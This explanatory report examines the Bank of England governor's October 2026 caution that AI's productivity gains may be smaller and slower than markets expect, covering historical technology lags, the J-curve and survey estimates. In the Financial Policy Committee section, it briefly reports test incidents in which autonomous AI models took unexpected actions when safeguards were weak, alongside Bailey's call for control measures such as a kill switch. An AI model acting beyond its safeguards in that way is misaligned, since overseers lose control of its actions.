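# The Bank of England's October 2026 caution against expecting a quick economic payoff from AI

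## What did the Bank of England say, and what was reported on 7 October 2026?

In early October 2026, the press reported a caution from Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, about the economic benefits of artificial intelligence (AI). Large sums are going into AI, and Bailey accepted that it could contribute a great deal to the British and world economies. But he said the effect may be smaller than financial markets expect and may take longer to arrive.

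The Bank of England is the United Kingdom's central bank. It issues banknotes, supervises banks and insurers, and sets policy through committees, two of which matter for the caution. The governor chairs both. The Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) aims to keep inflation at 2% by setting Bank Rate, the interest rate that influences borrowing costs across the economy. Its members vote after reviewing demand, output, costs and prices, and in September 2025 they voted to keep the rate at 4% (Bank of England, *Bank Rate maintained at 4%*, 2025). The Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looks for weaknesses that could damage the financial system as a whole and acts to reduce them. By law, its first duty is to financial stability and, subject to that, it must support the government's economic policy, including growth and employment (Bank of England, 2026).

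That ranking affects what the FPC says about AI. Because its first duty is stability, the committee has good reason to ask what would happen if the gains fell short of expectations, and much less reason to estimate how large they will probably be.

The gains in question are mostly gains in productivity, which means output per hour worked or, in some statistics, output per worker. Take an accountancy practice that completes 400 tax returns in 1,000 hours of work. If new software lets the same staff complete 500 returns in the same hours, output per hour has risen by 25%. If the practice instead takes on more people and completes 500 returns in 1,250 hours, its output has grown just as much and its productivity has not grown at all. Equipment matters too. Economists split the growth of output per hour roughly as follows:

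growth in output per hour ≈ (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + growth in total factor productivity

Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. If capital's share of income is one third, a 3% rise in capital, such as buildings and computers, per hour of work adds about 1% to output per hour, even if production methods do not improve.

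"Smaller" and "later" are separate claims about such gains. Suppose, using invented figures, that investors expect AI to raise national output by 10% by 2031. A smaller gain would be 5% by that date, while a later one would be the full 10% in 2036. If the gain is late, the country still ends up as rich as investors hoped, but it misses out on about half a year's output in the meantime (10% a year for five years). Firms that borrowed expecting the gain by 2031 have a harder time, because their debts fall due before it arrives.

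### From the committee's meeting to the headline

The headline of 7 October comes from ServerNews, a Russian trade site that covers servers and data centres. Ruslan Avdeev's *Банк Англии призвал не ждать скорой экономической выгоды от ИИ* (2026) relays an article from Computer Weekly, a British publication for IT buyers and managers. The Russian title translates roughly as "The Bank of England urged against expecting a quick economic benefit from AI", while Computer Weekly's was "Bank of England warns of AI debt". The retelling moved the emphasis from borrowing to delay and presented a remark by the governor as an appeal by the Bank.

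Avdeev's text is milder than his headline. He reports Bailey's view that AI's economic effect *may* fall below market expectations and *may* take longer to arrive than people had assumed. ServerNews gives no growth forecast from Bailey, no figure for the shortfall and no date for the benefit.

The FPC met on 25 September and the Bank of England published the committee's account of the meeting, the *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), on 30 September. The same day, Bailey published an essay on the Bank's website, "Frontier AI and the question of governance" ("frontier" AI being the most capable models of the day). Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, covered both the governor's call and the committee's view of AI that afternoon. On 1 October the BBC published an interview with Bailey by Mitchell Labiak and Faisal Islam, in which he talked about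 a possible fall in asset prices. Other outlets retold it within hours, including Pakistan's The News International in *AI boom could trigger severe market shocks, Bank of England warns* (2026). ServerNews posted its article on the morning of 7 October.

Neither of Bailey's two statements that week is an obvious source for the remark about smaller and later gains. *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) quotes Bailey's essay as saying that AI could bring "immense" potential benefits and might "contribute substantially to economic prosperity", which is close to the remark's opening concession. But the essay's argument was about keeping control of increasingly autonomous models, and the passages Ingham quoted do not discuss what markets expect.

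In the BBC interview, reported in *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026), Bailey did discuss markets. He said AI had "great potential to strengthen growth" and also "substantial risks", and that the Bank was watching the money going into it "very carefully". Asked whether an AI bubble could burst, he said "some correction of asset prices" was possible "at some point". In the remarks Dina quoted, he did not compare the size or timing of the economic gains with investors' hopes. The original of the October sentence has not been traced. Its wording comes from ServerNews' account of Computer Weekly's account, in translation, so it is not reliable as a direct quotation from Bailey.

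The substance of the October remark is better supported. The Bank had published its twice-yearly Financial Stability Report on 7 July, almost three months earlier. *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026) reports that the FPC pointed there to "uncertainty over the scale and timing of future productivity gains". The October remark was also about scale and timing. Bailey returned to the point on 9 November, in a lecture at the University of Zurich. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026) reports that he warned investors may be pricing in gains that arrive late or never. Celia Rowan's account of the same lecture, EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026), lists late profits among the dangers to financial stability, along with overvalued returns and a loss of public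 trust. The lecture came too late to be the source of the October remark, but it makes it unlikely that the October reports got Bailey's view badly wrong.

### The governor, the committee and the outside forecasters

Bailey is hopeful about the technology but wary of the price that investors have put on it. He told the BBC that markets currently treat every AI firm as a future winner, which past booms give little reason to believe, and that the Bank expects "some shocks". Hafsa Naeem Baig reported in The News International that the governor sees a risk of wider market shocks if company earnings or productivity gains fall short of expectations. He did not say how likely such shortfalls were.

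His view also has an optimistic side, which the October headlines mostly left out. In Zurich he said that AI investment helped explain why British economic activity had held up better than expected, especially in business services, although he did not estimate the effect. Investment Week's *BoE's Bailey* (2026) led with that part of the lecture the next day, under a headline about AI investment "already helping" the economy. The same lecture also produced a story about benefits that may never come, but the two stories are compatible because they concern different benefits.

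The FPC's judgement is collective and covers far more than AI. Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026) outlines the September record. The committee judged that linked weaknesses in the financial system had become more likely to cause actual trouble since its previous meeting. Yields on government bonds, the interest rates that investors demand from governments, had reached levels not seen since 2008 in several advanced economies. Hedge funds were still borrowing heavily to trade in gilts (British government bonds). The risks also included private credit (lending by investment funds in place of banks) and climate change, and Ingham adds the renewed conflict in the Middle East. In the committee's view, the system had coped so far, and most market movements had been gradual.

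The concerns about AI were both operational and economic. Incidents in test environments over the summer had shown that autonomous models could take unexpected actions when their safeguards were weak. According to ServerNews's account of the record, AI firms were also funding more of their investment with debt (some $450bn worldwide by early September, Dina reported). Their opaque accounts and circular financing, in which AI firms and their suppliers fund one another, made the risks harder to judge and could deepen losses if expectations were not met. The committee also observed that economic growth forecasts rely partly on AI greatly raising productivity, so the effects of a change in expectations about AI could spread beyond technology shares, even to government debt.

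The committee's position differs from the remark that ServerNews attributes to Bailey, the governor. The committee described "uncertainty over the scale and timing" of gains, which could be larger or come sooner than investors think, as well as smaller or later. The reported remark points in only one direction. An FPC member could believe that markets have the average outcome about right and still agree with everything in the committee's warning, because it concerns bad outcomes and how prepared banks and funds are for them.

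The committee's decision on bank capital fits that reading. Its main tool for such moments is the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that it can require banks to hold in good times and release in bad ones. It left the buffer at 2%, according to Financial News, and judged that British banks had enough capital and plenty of liquid assets. So the FPC saw the danger rising but did not think banks needed a larger buffer.

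The MPC did not join in the caution, although it would have to respond if AI changed how fast the economy can grow without inflation. Bailey did mention in the BBC interview that AI could speed up the staff work that supports the committee's decisions.

ServerNews followed its summary of the FPC record with a forecast from Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology purchases. The Bank had no part in the forecast. Gartner expects that investors in AI businesses may wait more than five years for a measurable return, and that AI investment as a whole will not reach a 12% return on invested capital before 2032. Gartner treats 12% as the minimum for the investment to be worthwhile. Return on invested capital is a firm's yearly operating profit after tax, divided by the money that shareholders and lenders have put into the business; at 12%, every £100 invested earns £12 a year.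 Under this forecast, AI investment could still be profitable before 2032, for example by earning 9% a year. Individual firms could also reach 12% much earlier while others lost everything, because the forecast covers all AI investment taken together.

The same article cites a calculation by the consultancy Bain & Company that the AI industry would have to bring in $6 trillion a year by 2031 to recover its infrastructure spending. Bain's figure is not a forecast of what the industry will earn, and neither number measures productivity. ServerNews and Computer Weekly write for people who choose software and hardware for their employers. For these readers, the narrower practical worry was that some suppliers of AI products may go out of business before the returns arrive, and others may raise the price of running a model to keep their investors content.

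### Spending, productivity and profit

Much of the confusion in the October coverage comes from the word "payoff" (or "benefit", or "return"), which can mean at least three things.

Spending on data centres is the quickest to show up in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a period. GDP includes investment, so a data centre adds to it during construction, whether or not anyone later finds a good use for the machines inside. Imports are subtracted, so if a company spends £100m on a data centre in Wales and £60m of that goes on chips from abroad, the direct contribution to British GDP is £40m. When Bailey said in November that AI *investment* was supporting British activity, he was describing an effect that can occur before AI has made any office more efficient.

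Economists care most about the benefit of higher productivity, because over decades productivity limits what an economy can pay its workers. That benefit depends on how firms use AI, and most firms that use it are not technology companies and own no data centres. It takes time to arrive, for reasons that also applied to steam and electricity.

AI firms' profits depend on how much customers will pay for AI, minus the cost of the chips, electricity and staff needed to supply it. Competition can keep that margin thin even when the product is very useful.

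Each of these can happen without the others. Building a data centre that sits half empty adds to spending but doesn't raise productivity. A law firm in Leeds that drafts contracts faster using a model running in Virginia raises British productivity without a data centre in Britain. An AI company can also profit while national productivity stays flat, for instance by selling advertising tools that help one shop take customers from another.

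AI could raise productivity without earning its developers a profit. This case bears most directly on the Bank's worries, and the FPC's September discussion touched on what could cause it. The committee noted that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were closing the gap with the closed models that firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell. ServerNews wrote that buyers may prefer the cheaper open models, which also tend to run on less powerful hardware. If an employer saves a thousand hours of work with a free model, the economic gain goes to the employer, its customers and perhaps its staff, but not to the companies that spent billions developing rival models.

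This leaves the October remark ambiguous. Bailey, as reported, compared AI's contribution to the economy with the expectations of financial markets. But share prices reflect what investors expect of particular firms' profits, and only indirectly what they expect of the economy. AI could raise productivity as fast as anyone hopes and still disappoint shareholders if customers kept most of the gain. Shareholders could also do well from a modest rise in productivity if a few firms captured nearly all the benefit.

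## Why would a powerful technology take years to raise productivity?

Bailey had made both points in the October remark four months earlier. On 2 June 2026 he told the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee that share prices could overstate AI's benefits even if those benefits proved large, and that investors could be too optimistic about how soon AI would raise productivity (*Annual scrutiny session with the Governor of the Bank of England*, 2026). He doubted that the gains would come quickly because similarly far-reaching inventions had taken decades to make whole economies more productive.

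Bailey had discussed that history at greater length on 21 May, in a speech at the Cutlers' Feast in Sheffield. *Can AI make cutlery?* (Bailey, 2026) started from Britain's poor growth. Between 1990 and 2006, the amount the economy could sustainably produce grew by about 2.8% a year, with productivity contributing 2.4 percentage points and labour supply 0.4. In the fifteen years or so since the financial crisis, it has grown by 1.3% a year, with productivity contributing only 0.4 points and labour 0.8 (the missing tenth is presumably due to rounding). Bailey did not specify whether he meant output per hour or per worker, but the fall is large on any definition. Over fifteen years, growth of 2.4% a year raises productivity by 43%, while 0.4% a year raises it by 6%.

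Bailey told the Lords that this growth rate acts as a speed limit for the MPC. Spending that grows faster than the economy's capacity pushes prices up. He described some "very naive" Bank calculations that assumed capacity had kept growing at about 2.5% a year, with the same pandemic, energy shocks and fiscal policy. In that case, he said, the country would now be having a very different debate about policy, particularly about the public finances. So the Bank has a reason to care when AI's gains arrive, even if the timing costs no investor any money.

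Bailey's explanation for the slowdown is mainly technological. It relies on the idea of a general-purpose technology, which firms throughout the economy can use, which keeps improving, and which leads to further inventions in many industries. He lists the steam engine, the internal combustion engine, chemistry, electricity, and information processing with the internet. He told his Sheffield audience that cheap steel does not qualify because it is a product, however widely industry used it. Each of these five technologies raised growth for a time, but the effect faded once the technology had spread everywhere. Growth slows if no new one is ready to take over. His most likely candidate for the next one is AI, working together with robotics. A month later, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, also described AI as the likely next general-purpose technology in *Agents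 of change* (Breeden, 2026).

The idea of a lull between technologies is the weaker part of this argument. Bailey's precedent is late Victorian Britain, when the gains from steam were supposedly running out and electricity had not yet taken over. But Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated that the fading of steam slowed productivity growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, too little to explain a national slowdown. The claim that new technologies are slow to raise productivity has better support and does not depend on the lull.

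### Steam, electricity and computers

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. By 1830, steam engines supplied 160,000 horsepower in Britain, no more than water power, and made up about 1.5% of the country's capital stock. The economic historian Crafts traces the delay largely to the cost of fuel. Early low-pressure engines burned so much coal that water stayed competitive for many uses. High-pressure engines burned far less but needed stronger boilers, and textile mills could not run them economically until the Lancashire boiler appeared in the early 1840s. One horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, then £13 in 1850 and £8 in 1870.

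Bailey's figure of eight decades runs from Watt's first engine to the middle of the nineteenth century, when steam began to contribute heavily to growth. In *Steam as a general purpose technology*, the published version of the research, Crafts (2004) dates the peak contribution to about a hundred years after Watt. The estimates below, from the 2003 version, show how small the early contribution was. Crafts compared them with figures for American computing, software and telecoms equipment, though the steam figures refer to output per worker and the American ones to output per hour.

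| Technology and country | Period | Contribution to productivity growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computing and telecoms, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

These numbers also bear on the "smaller" part of the October remark. Britain's annual productivity growth has fallen by two percentage points since the financial crisis. Steam in its best two decades would have offset less than a fifth of that fall, and American computing in its best six years would have offset most of it. Both count as general-purpose technologies, so calling AI one gives little idea of how much growth to expect from it.

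Electricity took about half as long as steam to raise productivity growth. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, and Bailey said the first meaningful boost to productivity growth came four decades later. Twelve days after the speech he told the Lords it took "about 50 years", so these dates are approximate. Around 1900, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories and only 3% of homes had electric lighting, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on the work of the economic historian Paul David. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

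The best-known complaint about such a delay came from the American economist Robert Solow, who wrote in a July 1987 book review: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this the Solow paradox. David answered it in *Computer and Dynamo* with an explicit parallel to electricity, arguing that firms needed time to build their work around the computer, as they had with the dynamo. David and Wright later supported the parallel with figures showing that computers and office machines supplied under 2% of the services American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and 18% by 1992, so Solow was writing in the middle of the build-up.

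Crafts's figures suggest instead that computers were raising productivity early on. From 1974 to 1990, computing and telecoms accounted for half of all growth in American output per hour (0.68 percentage points out of 1.36). Few people noticed this contribution in the statistics because growth from other sources was so weak. Crafts wondered whether the real paradox was that people had expected so much of computers so early, and one could ask the same about AI today.

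### Where the time goes

Bailey gave several reasons for the delay. One is that the original invention is rarely enough on its own. Steam needed better boilers, and most of its contribution at the peak (0.26 of the 0.38 points) came from railways, a later invention built around the engine. Electricity needed large central power stations and long transmission lines, which made bought-in power cheap enough for most American factories only after 1914. Price also causes delay. The University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* notes, in its summary of later work by Crafts, that equipment improves in small steps and gets cheaper gradually, so many firms sensibly wait.

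Firms also have to reorganise, and the electrification of factories is the clearest example. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The building had to be strong enough to support the shafts, and the machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. When factory owners first bought electric motors, they mostly kept this arrangement. In this setup, called group drive, each motor turned a section of the old shafts to power a cluster of machines. This saved some energy but did little to change how the work was done.

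The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Owners could then do without shafts and belts and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. They could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved faster and did not double back. They could also stop one department for changes without shutting down the whole plant. David and Wright argue that owners had not done this earlier largely because the old plants still worked, and an owner could not make money by scrapping a serviceable factory to save on shafting. The change needed no new scientific discovery in the 1920s, but it had to wait until a good investment climate in that decade gave firms reason to build new plants.

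The timing of the American gains also depended on the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and by the early 1920s the real hourly wage of American industrial workers was 50% to 70% higher than a decade before. That gave employers a strong reason to get more out of each hour of work, and rising numbers of high-school graduates gave them workers who could learn new routines quickly. British factories copied methods that the Americans had worked out by trial and error, and caught up in their use of electric power by the end of the 1930s, but they gained less from it. Growth in British manufacturing's total factor productivity rose only from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright suspect that training was part of the reason, because apprenticeships were in decline and Britain had put little in their place. Britain buys much of its AI from American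 firms, so this comparison is probably more useful to it than the forty-year figure. It may be able to adopt AI quickly and still gain less from it than the United States.

Bailey also points out that an invention can at first enlarge the old ways of working. In Sheffield, the early innovations of the nineteenth century led to growth in the traditional craft trades that people carried on at home. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) describes a similar pattern in cloth. The spinning jenny of the 1760s made yarn cheaper, which lowered the price of cloth, and people bought more of it. Demand for hand-loom weavers rose and so did their wages, until power looms ruined them. Even water power kept growing in Britain, from 120,000 horsepower in 1800 to 230,000 in 1870.

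When a machine speeds up one stage of production, the stages it cannot do become the bottleneck, and more people go to work there. A growing share of the workforce then uses the old methods, which holds down average productivity. Suppose AI let developers prepare planning applications in an afternoon. Councils would receive more applications, and if officers still had to read each one, councils would need more officers. Output per hour would rise at the developers' firms but hardly at all in the process as a whole.

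Bailey added that productivity may slow while firms experiment. "We may well be there on AI", he said. People who are learning a tool spend hours on attempts that fail, and managers run the old process alongside the new one until they trust it. His last reason was that statisticians are not good at valuing new things, such as data, or at judging how much an invention has reduced the value of the equipment it replaces.

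### The productivity J-curve

The best-developed theory of this early phase combines experimentation with mismeasurement. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018) starts from the fact that general-purpose technologies require firms to invest in things that are hard to see, such as training and redesigned procedures. Statisticians record a firm's purchase of a machine as investment, which counts towards its maker's output. If staff then spend a month learning to use the machine, statisticians record their hours and wages but no new asset.

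Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 hours of work produce 100 units of goods. Firms then adopt AI and, for three years, divert two of every 100 hours to training and redesign. In the fourth year they stop diverting hours, and the new methods raise the output of each hour by 5%.

| | Hours making goods | Hours on training and redesign | Goods produced | Measured output per hour | Output per hour if know-how counted |
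|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Years 1 to 3 | 98 | 2 | 98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Year 4 | 100 | 0 | 105 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

In year 1, measured productivity falls by 2%, even though people work as effectively as before and spend two hours on something valuable. In year 4, measured productivity rises by 7%, from 0.98 to 1.05, when the true rise is 5%. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

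Total factor productivity shows a further error. Over the three years, firms have built up know-how that cost them six hours of work, and like any other capital it ought to earn a return. If a normal return on it is one unit of goods a year, then one of the five extra units in year 4 is simply that return, and true total factor productivity has risen by 4%. Statisticians who do not know that the asset exists will credit the whole 7% to greater efficiency. Brynjolfsson and colleagues express the error in general terms:

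measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (know-how's share of income × growth in the stock of know-how) − (investment in know-how as a share of output × growth in that investment)

TFP is total factor productivity. In the early years, investment in know-how grows quickly while the stock is still small, so the last term dominates and the official figure is too low. Later, investment levels off while the stock keeps growing, and the official figure is too high. The error disappears once investment and the stock grow at the same steady rate.

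The J-curve can therefore hide only a limited amount of productivity growth. In the example, measured productivity falls in year 1, then stays at that lower level in years 2 and 3 because firms keep diverting the same two hours. To hold growth down year after year, they would have to divert more hours every year. For hidden investment of this kind to explain Britain's whole slowdown from 2.4% to 0.4% a year, with none of it having paid off yet, about a quarter of all working hours would now have to be going into training and redesign, which is not believable. The J-curve could explain a year or two of flat figures after AI arrived, but not a decade and a half of weak growth.

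Brynjolfsson and colleagues made a similar check for the United States, asking how much hidden investment in AI would explain the whole fall in GDP growth between 2000–07 and 2010–17. Their answer was $107bn for 2017. Recorded corporate investment in AI was then $26bn to $39bn a year, so each recorded dollar would have needed to come with $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment. They thought this plausible for 2017 but conceded that AI investment in earlier years was too small to explain much. But *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021), the published version of the paper, also looked at computers as a whole. It estimated that counting the hidden investment that went with hardware and software would put US total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

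That estimate depends on share prices. Nobody can observe know-how directly, so the method infers it from how far investors value firms above the assets on their books. This works if markets price firms correctly. If investors are overpaying for AI companies, as the Bank fears, the method would count the excess as useful know-how and predict a productivity surge that never comes. High share prices are therefore not independent evidence that the hidden investment is real.

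Evidence from inside factories avoids that problem. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about their use of AI in 2017 and 2021. Plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher had total factor productivity about 1.3% lower at first, other things equal. A second method, designed to isolate cause and effect, put the initial loss at 44%, but that figure applies only to businesses on the margin of adopting AI, and the researchers warn against treating it as typical. Among younger plants that survived, however, the same difference in AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021.

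McElheran and colleagues also identified some of what went wrong. Half-finished goods piled up, and firms bought robots and cut staff. Older plants gave up useful management routines, which explains roughly half of their losses. These losses were real, not only gaps in the accounts. That matters to the Bank because lenders and shareholders can wait out a measurement error, but a real fall in productivity leaves a firm with less money to pay them. However, the surveys cover factories and predate ChatGPT, so it is uncertain how far the losses carry over to an office that subscribes to a chatbot.

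### Is the past a good guide to AI?

An obvious objection to Bailey's caution is that the delays have been getting shorter. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention, with newer technologies spreading faster. The World Intellectual Property Organization's *How do new technologies diffuse* extended this work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years, which was again shorter for newer technologies. Both studies measure when a country adopts a technology, which normally happens before any effect on productivity. Kishtainy expects AI to raise productivity faster than earlier general-purpose technologies did, arguing that the gains from computing were already unprecedented in speed and size.

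Whether computing raised productivity faster than electricity did depends on the starting date. The American surge of the late 1990s came about 25 years after the first microprocessor but more than 40 years after the first commercial computers. Counting from those computers, computing was no faster than electricity. The starting date for AI is also unclear. Researchers named the field in the 1950s, the methods behind today's systems took off in the 2010s, and most office workers first encountered these systems in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. A forty-year rule can therefore support almost any conclusion about when AI will raise productivity, depending on the date chosen.

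Steam required boilers and electricity required wires, but most people who use AI reach it over the internet on a computer they already own. This removes one large source of delay, though it may not do so for everyone. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that only 22.8% of American manufacturing plants used any AI in 2021, despite widespread digitisation. Plants with recent systems, such as cloud computing, were more likely to use it, while older in-house computers made little difference. Factory owners in 1900 similarly delayed adopting electricity partly because of the machinery they already had.

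A deeper objection is that AI may be a different kind of technology. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, accepts that general-purpose technologies have usually worked gradually, but argues that AI could be more revolutionary. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, identified the essence of the Industrial Revolution as the "invention of a new method of invention", and AI may be another such method. If so, it could shorten the search for complementary inventions, which has caused much of the delay in the past. Bailey partly accepts this. Henry Bessemer, the steelmaker, had to think through the obstacles to using his discovery, draw up a plan, check it and then carry it out. Bailey said that AI that learns by trial and error could get much further through these steps with less time, money and human effort, which is why he considers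 it a "particularly potent" candidate. But the owners of old factories in the 1910s already knew about electric motors. They had sound financial reasons to put off using them properly, and faster invention would not have changed those reasons.

Three or four precedents are too few to support a forecast. They are also a biased sample, because economists reserve the term "general-purpose technology" for inventions that eventually transformed the economy and leave out promising ones that did not. Bailey's examples can therefore show how long successful technologies took, but not whether AI will be one of them. When David and Wright compared computers with electricity in 1999, they thought the past could legitimately be used to argue that it was too early for disappointment, but not to show that a surge must follow, still less when. By the same reasoning, the Bank can infer little from today's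 weak productivity figures about whether AI has failed, or from the earlier delays of eighty and forty years about how long it will take.

Bailey said in Sheffield that the cycle from invention to use might have shortened "drastically", with a new AI model now replaced after only three or four months, and he told the Lords that AI would be "a lot quicker" than steam or electricity. He still expects a wait because other firms change what they do more slowly than laboratories release models. In his view, new products and activities bring more valuable gains than automating existing tasks. A bank that uses AI to write the same reports more cheaply saves money, but it has not yet made a change comparable to the move to single-storey factories.

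Rapid releases of new AI models might even prolong the wait. David and Wright mention theoretical models in which growth is slow early on because adopters face risks that fall only as suppliers improve the technology and cut its price. A manager who expects a much better AI model by the summer has some reason not to rebuild a department around the current one. Bailey said only that it might be "somewhat longer" before AI contributes substantially to growth, and gave no number of years. A ten-year lag, a quarter of electricity's, would put the main gain in about 2032, counting from ChatGPT's release.

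## How much has AI added to British output and productivity so far?

Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, British firms estimate that AI has raised their productivity by about 0.5%. The figure comes from the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) of 5 November, the quarterly analysis behind the MPC's interest-rate decisions. The Bank considered AI as one of three explanations for why output per worker in Britain has picked up since early 2024. *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026), a commentary by a technology consultant in Sheffield, quotes the Bank's conclusion that there is "only evidence of a modest AI-driven rise in UK productivity growth".

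A gain of 0.5%, built up over three years, equals one extra day's work a year for someone who works 200 days.

### What the firms reported

The estimate comes from the Decision Maker Panel, the Bank's regular survey of UK business executives. Most of them are finance directors at firms with at least ten employees, and about 2,000 reply in a typical month. They mainly answer questions about their own firm's sales, prices, wages and hiring, but they also estimated how much AI had changed productivity over the past three years and how much it would change it over the next three. The effect is hard to estimate because a finance director has to compare the firm with how it would have performed without AI, which its accounts don't show.

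The Bank converts the firms' answer, a 0.5% gain over three years, into 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024 to compare it with annual productivity growth. Dividing 0.5 by three gives about 0.17 points a year, but a range makes sense because the 0.5% is already rounded and the firms' three years began before early 2024. The gain was worth 0.2 points a year if it all came after that date, over about two and a half years, and closer to 0.1 if a good part of it came earlier.

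Britain's annual productivity growth has fallen by about two percentage points since the financial crisis. At its present pace, AI would make up 0.1 to 0.2 points of that loss, or between a twentieth and a tenth. This contribution has come quickly by historical standards. Crafts estimated that steam also added 0.2 points a year to growth in output per worker, but that was between 1830 and 1850, more than sixty years after Watt's patent. The comparison is loose because Crafts used records of horsepower and costs, while the Bank used executives' opinions.

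The gains probably vary widely between firms. *Firm Data on AI*, an international survey on which the Bank draws, covered nearly 6,000 executives. More than 80% of the firms had seen no effect on either employment or productivity, according to *The Central Bank Measured Me And Found Me Underwhelming* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post written by an AI system. If British firms are similar, and ignoring differences in firm size, an average gain of 0.5% means that the firms that noticed any effect gained at least 2.5% on average.

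Self-reported estimates can be too low for several reasons. Staff may use a chatbot without telling anyone, so the finance director attributes the extra work to something else. Some of the gain also goes to customers. Suppose a translation agency uses AI for first drafts and halves its prices. If it sells the same number of translations, its revenue per worker halves, and an executive who measures productivity by revenue will see no gain. The panel also leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, a group likely to include new businesses built around AI from the start.

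Other errors make the estimates too high. The executives who answer have often approved the spending, and they may count hours saved as output gained even if nobody used those hours for anything else. They can also mistake business taken from a rival for a gain in productivity. An estate agent whose AI-written listings win clients from another agency will report a benefit, but the other agency is unlikely to tell the Bank that AI has reduced its productivity, so adding up the answers overstates the national gain.

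It is hard to say which errors are larger. But even if the true figure were twice what firms report, AI's contribution would still be modest, at 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year, well short of what Britain has lost since the crisis.

### Other reasons for the pickup

The Bank attributes most of the recent rise in output per worker to firms hiring fewer people, for reasons that have little to do with AI. One reason is the end of labour hoarding. In 2022 and 2023 recruits were scarce, so firms kept staff they did not need in case they could not replace them. For example, a firm with work for 95 people might have employed 100. If it lets five leave without replacing them when recruitment gets easier, its output per worker rises by 5.3%, even though the way people work has not changed.

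The other reason is the cost of low-paid staff. The minimum wage has risen, and so has employers' National Insurance, a payroll tax on top of wages. In April 2025 the government raised the tax's rate and lowered the salary at which it starts from £9,100 to £5,000, which raised the cost of low-paid jobs most in percentage terms. Heaton reports that the Bank believes these costs have reduced the number of low-paid jobs.

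Losing low-paid jobs raises average productivity even if the remaining workers produce no more than before. If a hotel group has 90 employees who each produce £60,000 a year and ten who each produce £25,000, the average is £56,500. Cutting the ten jobs would raise the average to £60,000, a 6.2% increase in output per worker that is larger than any AI has yet brought Britain, but total output would fall by 4.4%.

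Both explanations make it hard to measure AI's effect from the national statistics, because they overlap with it in time and look much the same in the data. A company that stops replacing receptionists after a tax rise may buy an AI telephone system in the same month, and its finance director may not know which decision caused the other. The end of hoarding also adds to growth only until the spare staff have gone. Neither the recent pickup in output per worker nor a slowdown next year would therefore be good evidence of whether AI is raising productivity.

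A better test is to look at the industries that use AI most, which should be improving faster than others if AI is behind the national improvement. The Bank looked at information and communication, a sector that includes software, telecoms, publishing and broadcasting and is among the most exposed to AI. Its productivity has picked up too, but it "has not risen above pre-Covid averages", which is consistent with an ordinary recovery.

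The test is suggestive at best. A broadcaster losing advertisers can lower the sector's average even while a software firm doubles its output. Firms in the early part of the productivity J-curve would also look unproductive for a while as they train staff and redesign their work. Still, the sector's figures don't support the idea that AI has already produced large gains that the economy-wide figures are too broad to show.

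### Jobs

In December 2025 Bailey told BBC Radio 4 that AI was likely to push British workers out of jobs while making the country more productive. Insurance Journal's *AI Threatens to Displace Workers, Bank of England’s Bailey Warns* (2025) called this his starkest warning yet on the subject. He also worried that AI might take over the junior jobs in which future senior staff learn their trade.

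Eleven months later, firms in the panel reported almost no effect on employment. The Bank's Agents, its staff around the country who talk to local businesses, "increasingly report" that firms using AI skilfully and on a large enough scale can automate routine administration and speed up knowledge work. They also hear that AI is making firms less likely to hire or to replace people who leave, but so far they have not found it displacing existing staff.

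These findings are compatible if the hiring effect is recent or small. They do not show that Bailey's worry was misplaced, because the panel's question about total employment is poorly suited to detecting a fall in graduate hiring. A firm that stops hiring graduates but keeps everyone else will report hardly any change in headcount for a year or two, though the change matters a good deal to the graduates.

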